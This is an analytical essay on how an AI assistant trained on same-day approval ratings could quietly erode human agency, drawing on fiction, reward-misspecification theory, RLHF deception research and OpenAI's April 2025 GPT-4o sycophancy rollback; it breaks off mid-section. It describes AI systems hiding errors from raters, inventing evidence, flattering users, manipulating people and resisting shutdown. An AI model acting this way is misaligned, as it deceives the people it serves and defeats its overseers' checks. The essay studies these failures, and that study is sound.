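# Hidden AI dictators: how a faulty system could remove human agency while people stay content

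## The scenario and where it comes from

A hidden AI dictator is a hypothetical AI system that in effect decides what people do, though they neither know this nor chose it for that role. The phrase is not an established technical term. The system has a faulty goal, but it need not want power or be hostile to anyone. People hand it more and more of their decisions, and because they stay satisfied, nobody raises an alarm. They lose agency, the ability to form their own aims and to influence outcomes according to those aims. The scenario as a whole is speculative, but researchers have studied several of its parts separately, and fiction writers described versions of it decades before any machine could have played the role.

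Suppose a company releases an assistant that several hundred million people come to use. In its first year it answers questions and drafts messages. The company asks users to rate each piece of help from one to five, and it trains the assistant to earn high ratings. By the third year the assistant plans people's evenings and weekends. By the fifth it pays their bills, moves their savings and picks their insurance, and it asks for confirmation only above an amount that most users have raised several times. Before elections it summarises the candidates, but each time a larger share of users skip the summary and just ask whom to vote for. The company forces none of this on anyone, and the assistant's ratings go up every year.

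The system has a small fault. Users rate each plan the same evening, and they rate plans that ask little of them slightly higher than plans that ask a lot. For example, a woman who sings in an amateur choir finds rehearsals tiring and sometimes comes home cross, so she gives Thursdays with a rehearsal an average of 4.1, and Thursdays with a delivered dinner and a good television series 4.4. The assistant starts to suggest the choir less often, and she misses a concert, then a season. Two years later she no longer thinks about the choir, and if a friend asked whether the assistant had served her well, she would say yes and mean it. Nobody at the company wanted her to leave the choir. The same bias towards easy and agreeable suggestions affects her savings plan and the candidate the assistant suggests to her before an election, and it affects everyone else who uses the assistant.

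The scenario breaks down into five steps:

1. The goal has a fault. Training pushes the assistant towards high same-day ratings, while its designers wanted it to help people live as they would choose to live.
2. The fault does not show in anything the overseers watch. The company watches ratings, complaints and the number of users who leave, and all of these look fine.
3. More decisions follow the system, first small ones and then large ones.
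4. People's wants adjust to what the system provides, so satisfaction holds up.
5. Reversal passes out of practical reach before anyone objects. The choir has folded, few people remember how to compare pension funds, and banks and shops have built their services for customers who have the assistant.

The scenario requires all five steps to occur together. If the fault showed up in the company's figures, engineers would repair it. If the singer still wanted to sing, she would complain or leave. A sceptic therefore needs to refute only one step.

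### What a fault in the goal is

No one can write "help people live well" in a form that a computer can maximise, so designers have to find a more indirect way to tell a system what to pursue. This task is called goal specification. Designers may write an explicit objective. They may also use a reward, which is a number that scores each thing the system does, and a training procedure that adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training has this effect even if the system does not understand the reward or care about it.

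An assistant's score usually comes from users or paid raters, who judge a sample of its outputs by giving marks or choosing the better of two answers. People can't judge every output, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The reward model then scores many more of the assistant's outputs, and training shifts the assistant towards those with high predicted scores. Training therefore ultimately rewards approval, which reflects how an output struck a person when they judged it.

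Approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The field has a standard cartoon of a bad proxy, which Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: designers want an AI to increase human happiness and tell it to measure success by the number of smiles, and it covers the universe with printed smiles. Nobody would overlook that failure. The choir case is harder to see, and a little arithmetic shows why. Write the rating of an evening as

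R = B + E,

where B is the real benefit to the singer and E is a small bonus for ease. Say that a rehearsal has B = 4.0 and E = 0.1, and that an evening of television has B = 3.8 and E = 0.6. The ratings come out at 4.1 and 4.4, and the worse evening wins. As long as plans differ a lot in benefit, a system that chases R also raises B, and the users really are better off. The bonus for ease decides only among plans that are nearly as good as each other. Unfortunately that covers a large part of ordinary life, and nobody can observe B directly, or the designers would have used it in the first place.

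Discussions of this subject often mention value drift, a term that covers two kinds of gradual change. One is a change in the system's goal, for instance when the company retrains the assistant on new data. The other is a change in what people want, which is called a preference shift when the system that serves those wants has caused it. In the choir case, the singer changes while the system's goal remains high same-day ratings from the first year to the last. The two kinds of drift can also reinforce each other. If the company retrains the assistant on new ratings from people whose wants have already shifted, the next version learns to serve the shifted wants, and nobody has kept a record of what those people used to want.

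### What the scenario is not

Several better-known fears about AI also involve people no longer being in charge, so they are easy to confuse with this one.

In a deliberate takeover, the system pursues its own aims, for example by deceiving its overseers or preventing them from shutting it down. An investigator with complete access to the system would find something like a plan. The assistant in the example has no such plan. The problem is that its users don't want to switch it off, although they could at any time.

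A coup by people who use AI has a human beneficiary, and the system carries out someone's instructions, so the problem lies with the person giving them. In this scenario, the company behind the assistant makes money from it, but no executive decided that there should be fewer choirs or that one candidate should do better than another. The scenario could easily become a coup if an executive noticed how many users ask the assistant whom to vote for before an election and began choosing its answer, and users would notice no difference.

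Economic competition can reduce people's influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Firms and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and people lose the influence they had as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this outcome gradual disempowerment. Giving the faulty assistant a better goal would at least bring its plans back into line with what its users would have chosen, but giving every company's AI better goals would not change the competition between companies. The two processes could well happen at the same time, and an observer would have trouble telling how much each had contributed to the loss of influence.

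### Three stories

Fiction writers who imagined this scenario had to decide where the fault lies and why nobody objects, and three of them gave quite different answers. Their stories don't prove anything about what AI systems will do.

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, Underhill, a struggling salesman of androids, finds that a competitor has opened in his town. The newcomers are small black robots called humanoids. A central brain on a distant planet controls them all under one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They offer every home a free trial, after which most people are glad to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank refuses Underhill further credit. When he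 drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and politely explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings.

Williamson puts the fault in the wording of the directive. Guarding people from harm has no upper limit, and it takes priority over obeying them whenever the two conflict. The inventor, Sledge, wrote the directive after his own discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he was thinking about harm, not choice. Most people like the service, and the humanoids operate on those who object. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the story, the surgery removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. Sledge himself is happy afterward. But the regime isn't hidden. Underhill understands within a day or so what is happening to him, though knowing doesn't help him.

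*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) presents a much gentler picture based on nearly the same rule. Its robots may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and they obey orders only within that limit. In "The Evitable Conflict", the book's last story, four great computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions. Small errors have begun to appear. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has fallen at a mercury mine in Spain. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines and, he believes, ignore their instructions. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are instead causing the errors themselves, to ease their opponents out of important posts. They have extended their first rule from single persons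 to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that their own destruction would do humanity the greatest harm.

Byerley assumes that people can always disobey the Machines, but Calvin replies that each act of disobedience becomes data for the next answer. Suppose a steelmaker regularly produces a tenth less than the Machine advises, and the Machine's target is 100 tonnes. It advises 111, and he produces about 100. He believes he is exercising his own judgment, but that judgment has no effect on the outcome. An adviser that can predict how people will depart from its advice does not need them to obey. An executive who deviated at random would escape, but he would run his company badly. The singer's assistant could learn in the same way that she always turns down its first suggestion and takes the second.

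Calvin sees no fault in the Machines. One could answer that their goal leaves out people's wish to have a say, and counts only the distress they would feel if they learned they had lost it. That would explain why the Machine refuses to account for the errors when Byerley asks, since the explanation would make people unhappy. Nobody objects because nobody knows, and Calvin herself admits that she is guessing. The head of the Northern region assures Byerley that "the Machine is only a tool after all". Asimov leaves the disagreement between Byerley and Calvin unresolved. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces it did not understand.

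Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970) is about a human dictator hidden behind a computer, though at first it looks like the purest case of the three. A central computer, UniComp, tells everyone where to live, what work to do and whom to marry, and monthly drug treatments keep people content. Children learn that deciding and picking are selfish. The computer has people killed at about 62, and they believe the deaths are natural. Under the installation, a group of "programmers" lives in luxury. Their leader, Wei, is the only person allowed to change UniComp's program, and he admits as he dies that he did it for the joy of control. His victims mistake his coup for administration. Life under UniComp would have felt the same without Wei, so an observer can't tell from people's contentment whether someone controls the system.

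Levin also lets his hero escape. When an earthquake delays a treatment, the drugs wear off and the man's old wants return. Later he blows up the computer, which sits in one place. The singer can't escape in either way, because no drug suppresses her wants and the assistant is part of every service she uses.

None of the three stories contains all five steps. Williamson's has the faulty goal but not the concealment, Asimov's has the concealment but leaves the fault open to argument, and in Levin's a man is in control. Williamson and Levin also both added force, in the form of surgery and drugs, apparently because they did not think good service alone would keep a whole population quiet. In the modern scenario, good service might be enough. That is a stronger claim about people than either novelist made, and it needs its own evidence.

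### Where risk researchers place it

Researchers who catalogue the dangers of AI have included the scenario, though usually only briefly. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by whether the danger enters before or after release, and by whether it comes from someone's intention, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. The singer's assistant belongs under mistakes. Yampolskiy lists goals misaligned with human values among the errors designers make before release, and notes that such errors can go undetected in a system already in use. He then mentions, in half a sentence, AIs that are meant to protect humanity but become overly "strict parents" and leave people no free will. He is mainly concerned with AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, which he considers the most important problem and the hardest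 to defend against.

Turchin and Denkenberger classified several dozen catastrophes more finely, by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is at work. They used separate columns for AI that does not share human values, AI that serves malevolent humans, and harm that arises from many agents interacting, which match the distinctions above fairly well. The hidden dictator comes closest to what they call failures of benevolent AI, and in particular to an AI that works out what would really be good for people and gets it subtly wrong. Some designers have proposed building an AI to work out what is good for people. Under a scheme called coherent extrapolated volition, it would calculate what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, instead of following their commands. Turchin and Denkenberger list ways this could fail. The AI might make people happier, more controllable and more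 alike while sacrificing love or creativity. It might protect individuals but destroy the small groups that sustain most human values, or it might freeze those values and stop them from developing naturally. Above all, it might do "some incomprehensible good against our will", after which people would lose the ability to define their own future and live "like pets or children".

This differs from the singer's case in two ways. Turchin and Denkenberger mostly have in mind an AI that has improved itself past all rivals and already rules the world, while the assistant is a product that people chose and could still cancel. Their benevolent AI also acts against people's will, which the assistant never does, because people's wishes have changed by the time it would need to. The pets-or-children outcome is an odd entry in their catalogue, since they define a catastrophe as human extinction or the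 end of civilization and expressly exclude the distortion of human values. A contented population that no longer decides anything fits the exclusion better than the definition. That may be one reason the scenario gets so little space in work of this kind, which tends to focus on deaths.

They also suggest that a mature AI may carry "sleeping" bugs, which its first programmers created by accident and which appear only at a very late stage. They are thinking of malfunctions that could bring a ruling AI to a halt, but a goal can have a dormant fault too. A same-day rating is a good measure of an email, and in the first year the company had no reason to use anything else. The same measure goes wrong when it is used to judge a decade of Thursdays, and by then several generations of the product have been built on top of it.

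The best-known public statement of this worry came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In July 2025, a banker in his audience asked what kept him up at night (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). Altman feared that a hostile actor might get superintelligence first and misuse it, and, somewhat less, that an AI might refuse to let people turn it off. He then described a third possibility, which he found harder to imagine but still "quite scary", in which the models "kind of accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, they become ingrained in society and far smarter than people, everyone relies on them though nobody really understands what they are doing, and society veers off in a strange direction without anyone intending harm.

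Altman gave a near and a distant example. The first was young people who say that they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and that they will do whatever it says. He called this really common among the young but gave no figures, so it is only an informed impression. The second was a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of "ChatGPT-7" but cannot understand it either, or Altman himself handing OpenAI over to the same system. He said that any one of these handovers might be the right decision, but society would still have moved a significant part of its decision-making to a system that learns from people and changes along with them in ways they do not fully understand. This point deserves the most attention because people cannot protect themselves by refusing bad handovers if every handover is a good decision.

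Altman's worry is broader than the five steps. He describes decisions moving to the system and hints that they would be hard to get back, but he doesn't mention a faulty goal. He said that living by the AI's instructions would feel "bad and dangerous" even if its advice were far better than any human therapist's. Earlier in the same conversation, he had firmly sided with those who see AI as a tool and not as a creature. That view is consistent with his worry, because decisions can drift to a tool that has no will.

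Altman still wanted the product despite this worry. He told the bankers that he would like an agent to use the internet on his behalf, answer messages and judge when to interrupt him. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he looked forward to his agent and other people's agents settling most matters among themselves and coming to their owners only when necessary, which is roughly how the singer's assistant works in its fifth year. He said OpenAI was "very far" from working that way internally, but he attributed this to not having tried rather than to any weakness in the models.

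Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a Washington Times opinion column (2025) that the handover may already have begun. His example was the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had told a business newspaper that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. The example is weaker than Kendal suggests, because a prime minister who asks for a second opinion, and asks whether his government should think the complete opposite, as Kristersson said he did, has formed a first opinion and is testing it. He would be in the position Altman described only if he stopped forming his own opinion first. He could then no longer tell good advice from faulty advice, because he would have nothing of his own to compare it with.

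## How a faulty goal can pass its tests

Engineers find most faults by comparing what a system does with a measure of what they wanted it to do. In the choir case, the company's only measure is same-day ratings, and the fault lies in those ratings. Whether a test reveals a fault depends a good deal on how the fault arose.

### Bugs, omissions and wrong lessons

A coding bug makes a program depart from its designers' instructions. For example, if a programmer at the company got an index wrong, training could pair each evening plan with the rating of the plan before it. The assistant's suggestions would become erratic, ratings would drop, and someone would look for the cause. Testing tends to catch bugs like this because the designers' measure still works and the system scores badly on it.

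An incomplete objective is much harder to catch. The program follows its instructions exactly, but the instructions leave out something people value. The same-day rating leaves out most of what the singer would get from ten years in a choir. A test that uses the same rating has the same gap, so an assistant that has come to favour easy evenings scores higher than one that hasn't. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains more generally that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the true objective. One of its examples is software that predicts where crime is most likely to occur. The predictions could be excellent and still not serve the purpose for which someone bought the software.

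A system can also learn the wrong goal from accurate data, a fault researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose users rated every plan accurately, but the company collected the ratings in a cold winter, when an evening at home was the best choice for most people. The rules "suggest what is best for this person" and "suggest an evening at home" would then score almost the same, and training could produce a system that follows either. In June the two rules would lead to different suggestions, so a test in summer conditions would expose the fault, but more winter data would not. Testing therefore catches this kind of fault if the testers think of a situation in which the two rules give different results.

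The hidden-dictator scenario mostly concerns incomplete objectives, for which extra testing of the usual kind only adds false confidence.

### What happens to the thing left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens to whatever a goal omits when a capable system improves everything else. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes. A person's utility U, a number that ranks states from worse to better, rises with each attribute. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the system raises this proxy step by step as far as the resources allow.

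If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The argument works even if the system has no representation of the omitted attribute.

Ending at the floor need not be terrible, since the floor might be tolerable and the gains elsewhere might make up for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which they don't. Choose any level of utility, however low. Under two conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it:

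- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.
- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.

The compactness condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of any attribute adds less utility than the last for the resources it takes, given some technical restrictions on how utilities and costs add up. The condition is also necessary for the result, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that the system optimises without permanently lowering utility. When the condition holds, choosing the J attributes better or using a different optimisation algorithm does not avoid the result.

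The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level, while the proxy keeps rising. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of the four attributes. The initial rise complicates testing, because even a company that could measure true utility would see an improvement in the early months.

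A smaller example shows when the damage happens. Suppose an assistant divides the ten units of effort in a person's week between comfort (c) and practice in making her own decisions (a). The week's true value to her is √c + √a, so the two count equally and have diminishing returns. Her rating reflects only √c. The assistant starts from an even split and moves one unit at a time from practice to comfort.

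| Comfort / practice | Rating, compared with 5/5 | True value, compared with 5/5 | True value, compared with previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 | +9.5% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| 7/3 | +18.3% | −2.1% | −1.6% |
| 8/2 | +26.5% | −5.1% | −3.1% |
| 9/1 | +34.2% | −10.6% | −5.7% |
| 10/0 | +41.4% | −29.3% | −20.9% |

The early steps seem to do her almost no harm, because at an even split one more unit of comfort is worth about as much as the unit of practice it replaces. The first step brings almost a quarter of the total rise in the rating and does less than 2% of the total damage. The last step does nearly two thirds of the damage, and by then the company has made five successful updates, each with a higher rating than the one before.

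The company would struggle to detect the early loss in a trial. Suppose it could measure true value directly, and that both true value and ratings vary between people by about 20% of their average. By the usual statistical standards, it would need around 70 people on each version to detect the 9.5% rise in the rating after the first step, but about 25,000 on each to detect the 0.5% fall in true value.

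These figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that the person starts from the best possible split. If she had started at 3/7, overworked by too many small decisions, the first two steps towards comfort would have helped her. The second is diminishing returns. If the value of her week were c + a, every split would be equally good. The third is that practice cannot fall below zero, which caps her loss at 29%. The theorem's unlimited losses require a much lower floor. Valuing practice as the logarithm of a would have a similar effect here, because the logarithm falls without limit as a approaches zero.

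The most important assumption is that the rating ignores practice completely. If it gave practice half its true weight, the assistant would maximise √c + ½√a and stop at 8/2, with a loss of 5.1%. A sceptic could reasonably argue that real people notice, at least dimly, that they no longer decide much, and that their ratings partly reflect this. If so, a faulty goal would still do harm, but it would stop well short of dictatorship.

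Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid this problem. If the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they take. This makes her better off as long as the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. Combining the two methods, with a slightly different choice of attributes, leads to the best state available. But to revise the proxy, she has to see the whole state of the world, including the parts the proxy leaves out, and judge it by wants that haven't changed in the meantime.

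### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate AI systems usually see only a small part of what the systems do. An assistant that moves a user's savings may work through dozens of web pages and forms, while the user reads only a two-line message before giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Relative Principals* treats these information gaps as a separate source of misalignment that often makes a misspecified objective worse.

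Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does with ratings given under these conditions. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for training a system on people's judgments, usually by way of a reward model. The usual mathematical account assumes that a rater who compares two courses of events, s and s′, prefers s with probability

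P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where G is the true total value of a course of events, β measures how consistent the rater is, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A rater who sees only part of what happened has to form a belief about the rest. In Lang and colleagues' model, she therefore judges by the value she expects given what she saw. Call it apparent value. They prove that RLHF, even with unlimited data, favours whatever behaviour has the highest apparent value.

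Write J for the average true value of the system's behaviour and J_obs for its average apparent value. The two differ by the rater's mistakes:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates. Now suppose that training settles on behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is really worse. J_obs is higher and J is lower, so E⁺ − E⁻ must have grown. Either she overestimates more than she would have, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or she underestimates less, and the system has paid a real cost to impress her. They call this overjustification. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur whenever training misses the best behaviour in this way, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater.

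In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and the user reads only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. Some invented numbers show how training comes to favour this. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, and half of all attempts fail. If the assistant hides nothing, the true and apparent values both average 2.5. If it hides errors, the true average drops to 2. But suppose a user who finds nothing in the log about the installation thinks it 90% likely that the assistant never tried (worth 0) and only 10% likely that it concealed a failure. She therefore values a silent log at −0.6, and the apparent average rises to 4.7. Training will favour hiding errors unless she is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a concealed failure, and few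 users are that suspicious of a tool that seems to work.

Overjustification can look like conscientiousness. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could summarise the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead spends the full hour going through everything in detail. The adviser learns more about the past week, but the project suffers. In the software example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a distrustful user may assume that the assistant skipped it, so the assistant learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read.

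In simulations of both software cases, the trained systems switched between behaviours at the predicted levels of suspicion, with no exceptions in the error-hiding case and four in the other. The raters were also simulated and the tasks were tiny, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often commercial systems behave this way. Calling the behaviour "deceptive" doesn't imply that the systems intend to deceive.

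One possible remedy is to build the rater's beliefs into training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. The method requires the company to know what each rater believes about events she did not see, and even that can be insufficient. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how much the user minds the suppression. For some cases, a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes the simpler change of giving the reward model only what the rater saw, instead of the full record, while it learns from her ratings.

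### Experiments with people

The mathematics shows that training can make approval and real benefit diverge. It is less clear whether this happens in practice, and one of the best-known experiments has not held up well.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on two tasks and asked people to check the results under time pressure. For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after RLHF, depending on the set-up, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators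 accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off so early that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so training can only make its arguments more persuasive. They then retrained one of the three set-ups with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller repairs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

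Wen replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues regard the truncation as a major bug, and note that the published paper doesn't mention it. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. When they put the truncation back into their new set-up, accuracy fell to near chance but the misleading behaviour did not return, so truncation is not a complete explanation. Still, we can learn little from the original figures about RLHF as a competent company would run it. The episode also qualifies the earlier point about coding bugs. The truncation, if it was a bug, had an obvious symptom, yet it got through peer review at a leading conference because the overall result was what everybody expected.

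A later experiment is closer to the choir case because people give their ratings before they see the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see product features that customers could not. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, would ask the assistant, decide whether to buy, and rate the conversation straight away. As the assistants were trained on these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real usefulness of the advice fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of those on offer did. Assistants that recommended restaurants and university courses showed the same pattern.

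Another language model simulated the customers and raters in training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 real people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on feedback that took account of whether the purchase suited the customer in simulated outcomes.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
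|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the advice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings given right after the conversation would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants, and might have preferred the harmful one. The harmful assistant's immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with how useful its advice had been.

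The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, and participants chose among prepared questions and spent none of their own money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current products. The study also differs from the choir case in an important way, because every buyer learned whether the product met the requirement and could then return it, while the singer never learns what ten more years in the choir would have been like. If the company asked her two years later to rate the assistant's plans again, her ratings might be just as high, since nothing in those years showed her what she had missed.

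### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often by flattering or agreeing with the user. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the company made and tested the update, and its reasons for releasing it.

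OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. According to its early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Similarly, in the half-weight version of the comfort example, the assistant stops at 8/2 only while practice keeps its weight in the rating, and it moves further towards comfort if something dilutes that weight.

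The update then went through four kinds of review. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to detect a model that was too agreeable. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but a few said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on related problems, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test and trial results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, which it later called the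 wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the next two days, it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), writing on his blog on 30 April, called the problem a "bug in ChatGPT's personality" and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it. It was not a bug in the stricter sense used here, because on OpenAI's account the training worked as built but rewarded the wrong things.

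OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it would do much less for the singer, who is still satisfied after two years.

The episode is good evidence that approval can hide a fault from a competent company with several layers of testing and 500 million weekly users. It is much weaker evidence that such a fault would stay hidden. The change in GPT-4o was sudden, so people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. The symptoms were visible in single replies, and some users found them unpleasant. OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it in a day. In the choir case, the suggestions shift over years,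 so no single evening looks wrong and nobody compares them with last week's. Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such slow faults get through, because companies can only write about the faults that somebody noticed.

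## How reliance on advice moves control to the system

The assistant in the choir case starts out as an adviser, and advice seems safe because people can ignore it. Some AI safety researchers have based a design principle called boxing on this idea. They would let a system answer questions but give it no means of acting in the world, so that even a badly misaligned system could do little harm. They have also worried from the beginning that people will act on the answers. The singer can ignore any one suggestion, but over several years she can come to ignore a smaller share of them without noticing.

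Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, built a mathematical model of how reliance on advice moves control to the system. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

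### How reliance grows

In Oberman's model, a system and a person interact in rounds. In each round the system sends one message, and the person either does what the message directs or does what she would have done anyway. The influence coefficient ε is the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0 she ignores the system completely, and at ε = 1 it acts through her. Her reliance changes from one round to the next by the rule

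ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

Here δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η measures how strongly the message builds new reliance. A plain, helpful answer has η = 0, while an engaging or flattering message has a higher η. The factor 1 − ε(t) is the room left for growth, so each message adds a little less than the one before. Suppose ε is 0.20 and η is 0.01. If nothing fades, ε rises to 0.208 in the next round, and if 1% of her reliance fades, it rises to 0.206. If every message builds reliance, ε approaches η/(η + δ), which is half of her behaviour when the two rates are equal and nearly all of it when reliance fades much more slowly than it grows.

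Oberman defines the person's power as what she can still guarantee, whatever the system advises. She fixes a plan for the rounds in which she does not defer, and the definition then supposes that the system sends the messages that are worst for her:

W(ε) = max over her plans, min over the system's messages, of the value she gets.

In his smallest example, she chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1, such as going to a rehearsal, and an easy alternative that she values at 0, such as watching television. Left alone, she would always choose the hard task. If the system recommends television every time, she goes to the rehearsal only in the rounds when she doesn't defer, so she can guarantee herself a value of 1 − ε per round.

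More generally, Oberman proves that the guarantee never rises as ε rises, whatever the person's goals are. The proof assumes that the system can recommend anything she could have done by herself, including carrying on as before. A system with more influence can then use the extra influence to recommend what she would have chosen anyway, so it can bring about everything it could before, and usually more. This assumption is realistic for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text. It would fail for a system that could only say "watch television", and such a system might do worse with an obedient user if its reward depended on her going out.

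### When building reliance pays

Whether a system trained for approval would build reliance depends on what reliance does to approval. Oberman assumes that a user who already defers to the system second-guesses its answers less and therefore rates the same answer higher. Approval in each round is

r = q + αε,

where q is the approval that the message earns by its content, and α is the extra approval that comes from reliance. A plain answer earns the highest possible q, which the example sets at 1. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and earns 1 − c. The system therefore gives up c now in return for higher approval in every later round. How much the later rounds count depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Approval n rounds ahead counts γⁿ times as much as approval now, so a high γ describes a patient system with a long relationship ahead of it.

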